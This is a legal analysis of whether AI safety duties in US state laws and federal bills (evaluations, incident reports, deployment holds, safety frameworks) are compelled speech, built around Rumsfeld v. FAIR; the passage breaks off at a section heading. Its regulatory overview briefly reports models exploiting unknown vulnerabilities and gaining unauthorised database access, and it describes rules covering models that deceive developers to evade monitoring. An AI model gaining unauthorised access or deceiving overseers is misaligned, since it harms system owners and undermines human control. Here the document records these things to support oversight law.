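# Rumsfeld v. FAIR and AI Safety Duties: When Compelled Speech Is Incidental to Regulated Conduct

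## The free speech rules and the safety duties at issue

In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the United States Supreme Court held that Congress could require law schools to give military recruiters the same access to students as other employers. The case is known as FAIR, after the association of law schools that brought it. The schools had to send e-mails and post notices as part of that access, but the Court held that this speech was incidental to a regulation of the schools' conduct.

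Twenty years later, the same distinction matters for artificial intelligence. State legislatures and members of Congress want frontier developers, the statutes' term for companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to test those models for dangerous abilities and tell an agency when something goes wrong. Some proposals would also keep a model off the market until officials approve it. The pressure for these duties is recent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that in the past year models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

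A developer that objects to such a duty can argue that it involves compelled speech, meaning words or other expression that the law orders someone to produce or carry. The government can cite FAIR and reply that the speech is incidental, a by-product of regulating conduct. Which argument is stronger depends on free speech rules that long predate AI.

### Whom the First Amendment binds, and whom it protects

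The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends the ban to the states. The ban applies only to government, so a newspaper that rejects an essay infringes nobody's constitutional rights, and neither does a company that makes a promise about its own products. The current federal arrangement with the AI companies appears to rest on such promises. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with a White House task force to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledges remain voluntary. A company that keeps a voluntary pledge has no compelled speech claim. It might have one if officials had extracted the pledge by threats, since the Court has long treated official coercion of private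 parties as government action.

The First Amendment protects corporations as well as individuals. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on corporate spending in referendum campaigns. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), it set aside an order requiring a California utility to put a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. An AI developer therefore has much the same speech rights as a pamphleteer, although courts give some kinds of business speech less protection.

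The utility's case also shows that the First Amendment covers orders to speak as well as bans on speaking. Two older cases show this more plainly. In 1942 the West Virginia State Board of Education ordered public school pupils to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. Schools expelled children who refused, and the state could prosecute their parents. Families of Jehovah's Witnesses, who regard the salute as worship of an image, sued, and the Court ruled for them in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). Justice Robert Jackson wrote that no official may dictate what citizens must believe in politics, religion or other matters of opinion, or force them to profess it. He treated the salute as a form of speech even though it is a gesture, so calling something "conduct" does not always take it outside the amendment.

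*Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) concerned the motto "Live Free or Die", which New Hampshire stamped on the licence plates of passenger cars. George Maynard, also a Jehovah's Witness, taped over it and went to jail for 15 days. The state argued that the motto helped the police to pick out passenger cars and encouraged pride in the state's history. The Court answered that the plate's letters and numbers already identified passenger cars, and that the state's interest in spreading a message, however worthy, could not outweigh a driver's right to refuse to carry it.

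Maynard never claimed a right to tape over the number on his license plate. The state makes every driver display that too, but the number helps it regulate driving, whereas the motto was there only to be read. West Virginia's order was an even clearer case of compelled speech, because it required nothing but the salute and the pledge. Disputes over incidental speech fall between the plate number and the motto, where a law has a practical aim and makes people write or say things to achieve it.

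The rule against compelled speech covers statements of fact as well as opinion. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past collections had actually gone to charity. AI safety duties mostly require developers to state facts, or something close to facts such as a risk estimate, so developers can invoke the First Amendment even when they aren't required to endorse an opinion.

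### How hard judges look

A court that finds a law burdens speech can still uphold it if the government's justification is strong enough. American courts use three main levels of scrutiny to decide how strong that justification must be.

Rational-basis review is the lowest level of scrutiny. The law need only be rationally related to a legitimate aim, and it nearly always survives. Courts apply this test to ordinary economic regulation, such as rules on restaurant hygiene or bridge strength.

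Under strict review, at the other end of the scale, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely pass. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes strict review as the default for content-based laws, which regulate speech according to its subject or message. An order to make a particular statement is usually content-based because it dictates what the speaker says. Viewpoint-based laws, which favour one opinion over another, are the least likely to survive strict review.

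Intermediate review lies between them and applies in two settings that are easy to confuse. The first involves laws that regulate conduct but incidentally restrict some expression. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a protester burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse. The Court upheld his conviction because the ban on destroying draft cards furthered a substantial interest in running the draft, that interest was unrelated to suppressing anyone's views, and the ban restricted expression no more than was essential.

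The other setting is commercial speech, meaning speech tied to a commercial transaction. Advertising is the core case, and courts disagree about how far the category extends beyond it. The governing test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which New York had barred an electric utility from running ads that encouraged people to use more power. Under Central Hudson review, a court first checks that the speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. The government must then show that it has a substantial interest, that the rule directly advances that interest, and that the rule restricts no more speech than the interest requires. New York's ban advanced a substantial interest in saving energy, but it failed the last step because it also blocked advertising for devices that would not have raised consumption.

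Courts can apply a more lenient test to compelled commercial disclosures. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Under Zauderer review, as it has since developed, courts ask whether the required disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial, whether it reasonably relates to a substantial government interest, and whether it is unjustified or unduly burdensome. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that most disclosure laws survive once a court decides that this test applies.

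Every element of the *Zauderer* test is now in dispute. Some judges would apply it only to disclosures that correct misleading advertising. The requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" became a serious obstacle after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), where the Court refused to apply the lenient test to notices that California had ordered crisis pregnancy centres to display, in part because they touched on abortion. AI companies have begun to use this uncertainty, most notably in xAI's challenge to California's law on training-data summaries. Sokhansanj and Arnold write that the same disclosure rule can have very different chances of being upheld depending on how a judge classifies it.

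These rules apply only if a court accepts that a law regulates speech, or at least expressive conduct, so the first dispute is often over how to classify the law. A New York statute let shops charge more for card payments than for cash, but did not let them post the cash price and announce a surcharge on top. A federal appeals court held that the statute regulated prices, which is conduct, and that the First Amendment therefore did not apply. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), the Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that a law requiring every New York deli to charge $10 for its sandwiches would regulate conduct, even though a deli would probably have to write "$10" on its menu. New York's statute instead left the amounts alone and controlled how merchants could describe them. The Court sent the case back for free speech review. The merchants had not yet won, but the state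 now had to meet a First Amendment test that it would have avoided under the appeals court's classification.

The $10 on the menu is the simplest form of incidental speech, and a government defending an AI safety law would like to use it as a model. But safety duties often require much more writing than a price.

### Three duties, and the documents that come with them

A mandated evaluation is a legal duty to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or to let others test it. Testers may, for instance, check whether the model can break into a computer network or will deceive the people monitoring it. The duty involves both conduct (running the tests, giving outsiders access to the system and paying for the work) and speech (the results). Existing law requires little of this. Illinois goes furthest, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*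 describes its requirement as a mandatory independent audit for large frontier developers. An audit is not quite an evaluation, since an auditor can check whether a company has kept to its own policy without running the model.

The federal SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two other federal proposals, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. The White House currently has only a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It finalised the text in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it.

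Incident reporting is the duty with the firmest footing in current law. All three states with frontier AI laws require developers to notify a government agency of a "critical safety incident". California defines these incidents to include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or a loss of control over the model, if death or injury results. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is harmed. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, found that an earlier federal draft left out both the deception scenario and the requirement of actual harm. The duty is mainly to produce a text, though a developer must detect and investigate an event before it can describe one.

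A deployment hold is a legal bar on releasing a model, or continuing to offer it, until a condition is met. No state has enacted one for frontier models. California came close in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed a version of the power. His plan, which is not yet law, includes emergency shutdown authority, baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight, as described in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). All three federal bills would let the government block dangerous models. A hold mostly requires a company to refrain from something and compels very little speech, perhaps an application and some supporting papers. Whether releasing a model is itself a kind of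 speech is a separate and harder question.

Every state law also requires developers to publish documents. The main one is the safety framework, a developer's written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. California requires a large developer to write a framework, follow it and post it on its website. It also requires a transparency report whenever a developer releases a new frontier model. Incident reports go to an agency, but these documents go to the public, and they are the requirement that most resembles ordinary compelled speech.

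### What is law in December 2026

The three state laws are similar. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and treats mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, came first. According to Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025), its effective date is 1 January 2026. The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserves its heaviest duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. It targets "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people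 or damage of $1 billion. The act also counts deaths and requires the harm to arise from a single incident.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill, but amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the act as pairing incident reporting with an oversight office, and the California, New York and Illinois laws as apparently coordinated. The Illinois law, the last of the three, is SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The legislature sent it to the governor on 26 June 2026, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

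None of the three laws sets a standard for what a model may output. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois act to securities regulation because, on its face, it gives the state no power to declare models or outputs good or bad and leaves the public to draw its own conclusions from what developers publish. That helps the states against any charge of viewpoint discrimination. It is less helpful for arguing that the compelled speech is incidental to regulated conduct, because a law that works by making companies publish is hard to describe as regulating something else.

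| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Outside checks on developers or models | Government power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No general duty | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | No general duty | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Independent audits of large developers | None |
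| FRONTIER Act, as revised | House proposal | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Independent verification organisations | Approval before any release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Power to block release; emergency halting orders |

The measures in Congress are all still proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, as *Congress moves at tech pace* noted at the time. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support, and the new version is the least prescriptive of the three texts, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would set up a full licensing regime. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the SAFE AI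 Act as a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its main weakness, they say, is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once.

As things stand, federal legislation would probably add to the state duties. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs calling the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". However, Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a developer may choose to follow a federal standard instead of the state's once a state agency has recognised the federal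 standard as at least substantially equivalent. In California and New York this option covers only incident reporting, while Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits.

Because the three states' laws have such similar definitions and duties, a ruling against one would give developers a ready-made argument against the other two, although the states are in different federal appeals circuits and a decision in one would not bind the others. A court can also rule on each provision of a law separately, upholding the audit requirement and striking down the requirement to publish a framework, or the reverse. A government that relies on FAIR will therefore have to show what conduct the required words serve in each provision. That analysis has to start by identifying which acts and which words each duty requires.

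## What the Supreme Court decided in Rumsfeld v. FAIR

FAIR concerned the ordinary work of a law school careers office, such as booking interview rooms, putting employers' leaflets in students' mailboxes and e-mailing students about visits. Law schools had long withheld these services from employers that discriminated by race, sex or religion. In the 1970s they began adding sexual orientation to these grounds, and in 1990 their national association voted unanimously to do the same. By the time a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, decided *Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights v. Rumsfeld* in 2004, virtually every law school had such a policy.

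The military could not comply with these policies because it excluded gay people. Under "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", which Congress enacted in 1993, the services discharged members who engaged in homosexual acts, said they were gay, or married someone of the same sex. *Military Recruitment on High School and College Campuses* (Burrelli and Feder, 2009) describes the attempts to keep recruiters off campus as a response to this policy. Some law schools had begun turning recruiters away in the 1980s, while earlier versions of the ban were in force.

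In 1994 Representative Gerald Solomon of New York proposed cutting off Defense Department money to any university that kept military recruiters out. The department thought the measure unnecessary and feared it would harm its research programmes, but the House passed it by 271 votes to 126. Congress later extended the measure to money from several other departments, but exempted student aid.

At first the Solomon Amendment required schools to do little more than let military recruiters onto campus, and schools found ways to comply while showing their disapproval. Harvard let recruiters work through its Veterans Association, without help from its placement staff. Boston College kept the military's literature in the library instead of the careers office. The Defense Department accepted such arrangements until the attacks of September 2001, then insisted that schools treat military recruiters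 the same as other employers. Yale had been willing to lend the military an interview room in the law school, but the department now wanted the careers office to arrange the interviews and post the notices too. According to the Third Circuit, every law school that took federal funds had suspended its policy for military recruiters by the 2003 recruiting season.

FAIR sued that September. A federal district judge in New Jersey refused to block the law, but doubted that a statute about "entry" could support the department's demand for equal treatment. Congress removed that doubt in 2004 by writing the demand into the statute. A university now loses the money if its law school or any other part gives military recruiters access that is not "at least equal in quality and scope" to what any other employer gets. The statute exempts universities with a long religious tradition of pacifism.

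In November 2004 the Third Circuit ruled 2–1 for the schools. It held that recruiting is expression, and that the law made schools propagate the military's message by sending emails and posting notices, accommodate it by including recruiters in interviews and receptions, and subsidise it with staff time. The majority applied strict scrutiny, and the government lost because it had produced no evidence that it needed the schools' help. Judge Ruggero Aldisert dissented, arguing that the law governed conduct and affected speech only incidentally.

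The Supreme Court decided *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* on 6 March 2006, reversing the lower court by eight votes to none. Justice Samuel Alito took no part. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the only opinion, on pages 51 to 70 of volume 547 of the *United States Reports*. He first rejected a reading of the statute suggested by some law professors, under which a school that shut out every employer with a discriminatory policy would be treating the military equally (pages 56 to 58). The statute compares the access that recruiters actually receive, whatever the school's reasons, so the military must get the same access as the most favoured employer.

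### The funding condition (pages 58 to 60)

The Solomon Amendment let universities choose between admitting military recruiters and losing federal money. At oral argument, according to The New York Times, Chief Justice Roberts told the schools' lawyer, Joshua Rosenkranz, that the schools believed in their message, but not "to the detriment of $100 million".

The Court might have stopped there, because in *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984) it had rejected, with little discussion, a private college's First Amendment objection to a federal funding condition on the ground that the college was free to decline the funds. But other decisions hold that the government may not withhold a benefit on a basis that infringes free speech, even from someone who is not entitled to the benefit. This rule is called the unconstitutional conditions doctrine.

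Roberts did not need to decide when a funding condition goes beyond what *Grove City* allows and becomes an unconstitutional condition. He reasoned that a condition cannot be unconstitutional if Congress could impose the same duty directly. He therefore spent the rest of the opinion on whether Congress could have ordered law schools to give military recruiters equal access.

That choice is much of the reason FAIR applies broadly. If the schools had lost because they could turn down the money, the case would be of little use to a state that regulates companies it does not fund. A challenger also cannot dismiss the discussion of direct orders as an aside, because the Court upheld the condition only after concluding that a direct order would be valid.

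The Constitution empowers Congress to raise and support armies, and the Supreme Court repeated an earlier statement that judicial deference is "at its apogee" when Congress uses that power. Roberts wrote that courts should not ignore the purpose of such laws, though the laws remain subject to the First Amendment. He added that Congress deserved no less deference for having used a funding condition instead of a command.

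### A rule about what schools do (page 60)

Roberts then wrote that, as a general matter, the statute regulates conduct, because it requires law schools to give recruiters equal access and leaves the schools free to say what they like about the military's policies.

At oral argument, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg asked what a school could do while a recruiter was in the room. Solicitor General Paul Clement, arguing for the government, replied that it could put up signs by the door and even help organise student protests. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought this went too far. According to Slate, he asked whether a school could arrange for everyone to jeer at the recruiters and the applicant and still call that equal access, and Clement said the statute would allow it.

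On page 60 of the opinion, Roberts cited Clement's concession that schools could protest. This addressed one of the Third Circuit's main worries, that "equal" treatment might prevent schools from disowning the military's message because they did not disown the messages of law firms. Given that concession, the statute did not restrict the schools' own speech. A law that required the same access but also barred schools from criticising the recruiters would have been much harder to defend.

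Roberts also wrote that the statute does not require schools to say anything. Taken literally, that is wrong, and he conceded almost immediately that some of the required services "clearly involve speech". So although the Court classified the statute as a regulation of conduct, it still examined the speech that schools had to produce, the speech they had to host and the message they said they sent by turning recruiters away.

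### The e-mails and notices (pages 61 to 62)

A school that e-mails students on behalf of law firms has to do the same for the Army. Roberts gave the example of a message telling students that a recruiter would be in Room 123 at 11 a.m. He accepted that compelled statements of fact like this one are subject to First Amendment scrutiny, and cited *Riley*, the case about professional fundraisers. FAIR therefore does not support the argument that an order to state facts raises no free speech issue.

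The Court nonetheless held that this speech was "plainly incidental" to the regulation of conduct. It did not define "incidental", but it gave several reasons for distinguishing the e-mails from the pledge in *Barnette* and the motto in *Wooley*.

First, Congress did not dictate the content of the e-mails. No official drafted them, and a school could word them as it wished. A notice of an Army interview has to mention the Army and the interview, but those details come from the event itself, just as the "$10" on a deli's menu comes from the price of the sandwich. The Third Circuit had considered those details enough to make the school speak for the military.

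A school also owed the military recruiting services, such as sending e-mails, only "if, and to the extent," it provided them to other recruiters. A school that sent no e-mails for other recruiters did not have to send any for the Army. The Third Circuit had seen this feature as a defect, because schools might cut back their help to all employers in order to owe the military less. It compared them to a newspaper that stops criticising candidates to avoid having to print their replies. Roberts thought the same feature showed how little the statute had to do with any particular message.

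Chief Justice Roberts also pointed out that the schools did not have to endorse anything. He wrote that equating a scheduling e-mail with a forced pledge of allegiance "trivializes the freedom protected in *Barnette* and *Wooley*".

Roberts took the principle behind this reasoning from an earlier case about ice peddlers in Kansas City, Missouri. In the 1940s, a union represented about 160 of the city's 200 ice peddlers and wanted the rest to join. It persuaded every wholesaler except Empire Storage and Ice to stop selling to non-union peddlers. When Empire refused, the union picketed its premises. Most of the truck drivers who worked for Empire's customers belonged to unions and would not cross the picket line, and Empire's business fell by 85 per cent. Yet Empire could not lawfully agree to the union's demand, because Missouri law made such an agreement a crime.

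In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a state court's order to stop a union's picketing. The union argued that its placards were peaceful and told the truth about a labour dispute. Justice Hugo Black treated the placards as an inseparable part of an unlawful attempt to restrain trade. He wrote that a state does not abridge free speech merely because the conduct it outlaws was partly "initiated, evidenced, or carried out by means of language". He reasoned that because people make agreements by talking and writing, a contrary rule would make laws against price-fixing and similar conspiracies almost impossible to enforce.

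Roberts quoted that passage in FAIR and added his own example. Congress can forbid employers to discriminate by race in hiring, which will require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". In his view, that requirement does not mean the law regulates the employer's speech.

Both illustrations fit the schools' case imperfectly. Missouri stopped people from displaying placards, and the employer has to remove a sign, whereas the schools had to send messages they didn't want to send. Roberts did not explain why a principle about forbidden words should also cover required ones. The best explanation is probably that the words are part of the regulated conduct in each case. An employer that leaves the sign up is still turning Black applicants away, whatever its hiring managers intend. Likewise, a school that gives the Army a room but doesn't e-mail students about it has given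 the Army less than it gives a law firm.

This explanation seems to apply only when the law's practical aim would fail, at least partly, without the words. It therefore excludes laws where the legislature wanted the words themselves and the "conduct" is only the act of producing them. Otherwise, West Virginia could have described its flag salute as a regulation of how pupils begin the school day.

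The opinion also leaves unclear which test applies to the e-mails. The Supreme Court said they are subject to First Amendment scrutiny but applied no named test to them. The opinion could mean that compelled speech needs no further justification once a court finds it incidental to valid regulation of conduct. It could also mean that the government must still satisfy the intermediate test from *O'Brien*, the draft-card case. Roberts later applied that test to the schools' refusal to help recruiters, but not to the e-mails. The choice between these readings matters most when a government has a plausible aim but little evidence that its law works.

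The Court addressed the subsidy claim only in a footnote, on page 61. Roberts wrote that the schools' help to military recruiters was minimal, involved no payment and went to every employer that recruited on campus. The Court had also held a year earlier that citizens have no First Amendment right to avoid funding the government's own speech, and an Army recruiter speaks for the government. That last reason would not directly apply to a company that has to pay a private auditor.

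### Hosting the recruiters (pages 63 to 65)

The schools also objected to hosting recruiters, who speak for themselves on campus. The Court had sometimes upheld objections to forced hosting, most notably in *Hurley* (a parade), *Tornillo* (a newspaper) and *Pacific Gas* (a company newsletter). Roberts distinguished those cases, reasoning that the forced inclusion had altered the host's own message. Law schools, he wrote, "are not speaking when they host interviews and recruiting receptions", which they do to help their students find jobs.

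The schools replied that equal treatment would itself send a message, because students might conclude that the faculty saw nothing wrong with the military's policy. Roberts answered with *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980). In that case, some high school students set up a table at a large shopping centre in Campbell, California, to collect signatures against a United Nations resolution on Zionism. A security guard told them to leave because the centre banned all petitioning, and they sued. California's highest court held that the state constitution gave them a right to petition there. The owner, Fred Sahadi, then argued that the First Amendment protected him from having to provide a forum for other people's speech.

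The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Sahadi, mainly because he had opened the centre to the public, so shoppers were unlikely to mistake the students' views for his. It added that California had not prescribed a message and that Sahadi could post signs near the table disclaiming what the students said.

Roberts found the law schools in much the same position. A recruiting visit does not imply that the school agrees with the recruiter, and the statute left schools free to say that they disagreed. The Court had already accepted that high school students can tell speech a school sponsors from speech the law requires it to permit, and Roberts wrote that law students can surely do the same.

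The comparison extends *PruneYard* somewhat beyond its facts. Anyone can walk into a shopping centre, but a careers office chooses which employers to help, and before the Solomon Amendment law schools had made that choice partly on moral grounds. The Supreme Court did not mention this difference and relied on the low risk of confusion and the schools' freedom to object.

The Third Circuit had argued that the schools' freedom to object did not remove the compulsion, because a speaker who must answer someone else's message is still pressured to speak. It pointed to hundreds of protest e-mails, posters and meetings that the recruiters' visits had provoked at the schools. Roberts did not discuss that evidence. Under his reasoning he did not need to, because a school is not speaking when it hosts a recruiter, so there was no interference with its speech for a disclaimer to remedy. The right to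 object was a supporting reason, and it might not have saved a law that altered the schools' own message.

### Turning recruiters away as a form of protest (pages 65 to 68)

The schools also argued that treating the military worse than other employers expressed their disapproval, and that the statute suppressed this expression by forbidding it.

The First Amendment protects some conduct, and in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989) the Supreme Court held that this includes burning an American flag in protest. But Roberts limited this protection to conduct that is inherently expressive, and he considered how an observer would interpret a law school sending military recruiters to another part of the campus. The observer might suspect a protest, but might just as well think that the law school's rooms were full or that the recruiters preferred the other building. Only the school's explanation would reveal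 the message, and the Court treated the need for an explanation as "strong evidence" that the conduct was not inherently expressive.

Roberts argued that any other approach would let people turn conduct into speech "simply by talking about it". He gave the example of someone who announces that he will express his disapproval of the Internal Revenue Service by refusing to pay income tax. If that announcement made his refusal speech, courts would have to review the tax code under the First Amendment every time a protester withheld payment.

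Roberts added an alternative holding that the statute would survive the Court's test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) even if the schools' conduct were expressive. Under that test, a law may restrict expression no more than is essential to serve the government's interest.

The Third Circuit had thought that the Solomon Amendment exceeded that limit. The judges reasoned that the military could attract lawyers by other means, such as repaying their student loans or advertising on television. They also objected that the government had produced no evidence, not even an affidavit, that the law had helped recruitment, and they thought it might have done harm by provoking protests.

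On page 67 the Supreme Court applied a standard that was much easier to meet, from *United States v. Albertini* (1985). Under it, a neutral regulation restricts speech no more than is essential if it promotes a substantial interest that the government would achieve less effectively without the regulation. Roberts found this standard met because the military would recruit less effectively on worse terms than other employers. He cited no data and considered the alternatives irrelevant.

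### Freedom of association (pages 68 to 70)

The First Amendment also protects people who join together to speak. In *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000), the Court had relied on this right when it held that New Jersey could not make the Boy Scouts accept a gay scoutmaster. The Third Circuit was persuaded that the law schools' case was similar. The Scouts had believed that a gay leader would undermine their message, and the law schools believed that hosting an employer that excluded gay people would undermine theirs. *Dale* required judges to defer to an association's view of what would impair its expression.

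Roberts replied that *Dale* was about membership. The scoutmaster would have joined the organisation and helped lead it, whereas recruiters are outsiders who come to hire students and then leave. A group cannot defeat a law that requires access simply by asserting that contact with the visitors would impair its message.

The right of expressive association covers more than a group's choice of members. For example, the Supreme Court had struck down laws that made groups disclose their members, because such laws can make people reluctant to join. The Court found no such effect here, since military recruiters' visits did not make belonging to a law school less attractive, and students and faculty could still denounce the military's policy.

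The schools had lost on every ground, and on 9 May 2006 the Third Circuit affirmed the district judge's ruling against them. In 2010 Congress repealed "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", the policy that had provoked the dispute, but left the Solomon Amendment in place. *Campus access for military recruiting and Reserve Officer Training Corps (ROTC)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still bars the Defense Department from making grants to universities that restrict recruiters' access.

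### Where the Court relied on military deference

How far FAIR applies to civilian regulation depends on how much of its reasoning rests on Congress's power to raise armies. Two steps plainly draw on that power. One is the discussion of the funding condition, where Roberts insisted that Congress deserved as much deference when it set a condition on funding as when it issued a direct command. Even there, the rule that a condition is valid if a direct order would be valid comes from a case about property tax exemptions.

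The other is the *O'Brien* analysis. When the Third Circuit asked why the military could not use other methods, Roberts answered that this was "a judgment for Congress, not the courts", and cited the constitutional clauses on armies and navies. *O'Brien* was about the draft, and there too the Court called Congress's power over the armed forces broad and sweeping. A civilian agency can invoke the *Albertini* standard because it is worded generally, but an agency that offers as little evidence as the Defense Department did can't count on the same deference.

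Roberts cited no military authority for the other steps. He supported them with decisions about ice wholesalers, a shopping centre and a burned flag, and with hypothetical examples of a racist employer and a tax protester. One of these steps, the finding that the e-mails were incidental, matters most for laws that compel speech.

A challenger can still argue that the decision depended on its military setting. In a passage on deference that precedes the free speech analysis, the Supreme Court said that a law's military purpose counts when judges decide whether it is constitutional. The argument has some force, because nobody can know whether eight justices would have agreed so readily if the recruiters had come from a civilian agency such as the Department of Agriculture. Since 2006, appeals courts have had to decide whether FAIR applies outside the military setting.

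### Questions to ask of any duty

Roberts did not set out a test for deciding when compelled speech is incidental. This report reconstructs the questions below from his reasoning and cites the pages that support each one.

1. What does the law require someone to do, apart from speaking or writing? (Page 60)
2. Do the required words help to carry out that act, so that it would be incomplete without them? (Page 62)
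3. Does the law leave the content to the speaker, or does it prescribe a text or an opinion? (Page 62)
4. Does the duty to speak arise only when the speaker already does the same for others? (Page 62)
5. Does the duty alter a message of the speaker's own, and may the speaker openly disagree? (Pages 63 to 65)
6. Would an observer see a message in the regulated conduct without an explanation? If so, does the law pass the *O'Brien* test? (Pages 65 to 68)

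A government that cannot answer the first question can hardly use FAIR at all, because speech cannot be incidental to conduct that the law does not regulate. The second question is implicit in the *Giboney* quotation and the sign example, though Roberts never put it in those terms.

The fourth is the hardest to weigh. The Solomon Amendment required equal treatment, so a school's duty depended on what it did for other employers. Most regulation does not depend on such a comparison. A statute that orders every large AI developer to report certain incidents applies whether or not the developer writes reports for anyone else. If the comparison with other recruiters was essential to the result, FAIR covers little beyond laws on equal access. The example of the sign suggests it was not essential, since a ban on racial discrimination in hiring binds an employer regardless of how it treats anyone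 else's signs. But that example is about taking words down, so it does not settle the question.

The third question is a matter of degree. A notice that a recruiter will be in Room 123 is at one end, and the Pledge of Allegiance is at the other. Many disclosure laws fall in between, because they let the company choose the wording but list the subjects it has to cover, and some of those subjects require the company to make judgements as well as report facts.

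## Hurley, 303 Creative and Moody: laws that change a speaker's own message

Chief Justice Roberts distinguished FAIR from three earlier decisions, about a newspaper, a utility and a parade, in which the law had interfered with the host's own message. Justice Elena Kagan turned this distinction into a rule in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). An order to provide a forum for someone else's views raises a First Amendment question only if the host is engaged in its own expression and the access would alter or disrupt it. A government that relies on FAIR therefore needs to know what the Supreme Court counts as the host's own expression and as disrupting it.

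### A newspaper's columns and a utility's envelopes

Florida once required any newspaper that attacked a candidate's record to print the candidate's reply free of charge. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, demanded space in the *Miami Herald* after it published editorials against him, and the paper refused. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down the statute. It sympathized somewhat with the complaint that a few media owners could shape public opinion, but it held that editors decide what goes into a paper and that Florida could not make any of those decisions for them.

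The statute also penalised criticism, because the paper had to print a reply only if it attacked a candidate. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *The Law of Compelled Speech* (2018), compares such duties to a tax on particular kinds of speech, since a speaker can avoid them by staying quiet. Under the Solomon Amendment, a law school's duty to military recruiters depended on the services it gave other employers, so criticising the military did not add to that duty.

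*Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986) extended *Tornillo* to a company outside the news business. The utility enclosed a newsletter with its bills that included its views on energy policy. California's utilities commission ordered it to give the envelope's spare space, four times a year, to a consumer group that opposed it. The Court ruled for the utility, but without a majority opinion. Four justices objected that the commission had chosen the group because it disagreed with the utility, and that carrying speech it opposed would alter the utility's own message. They also thought the utility would feel pressure to answer what the group wrote.

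That last reason has held up poorly. Volokh points out that it would have applied equally to the law schools in *FAIR*, which lost. He found no lower court that had struck down a law on this ground, apart from two decisions that higher courts reversed and one on nearly identical facts. When Kagan summarized *Pacific Gas* in *Moody*, she left out the pressure and relied on the altered message. A company therefore has a weak argument under these cases if it objects only that a duty will force it to explain itself in public. It needs to identify a publication or other expression of its own that the duty would change.

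### A parade

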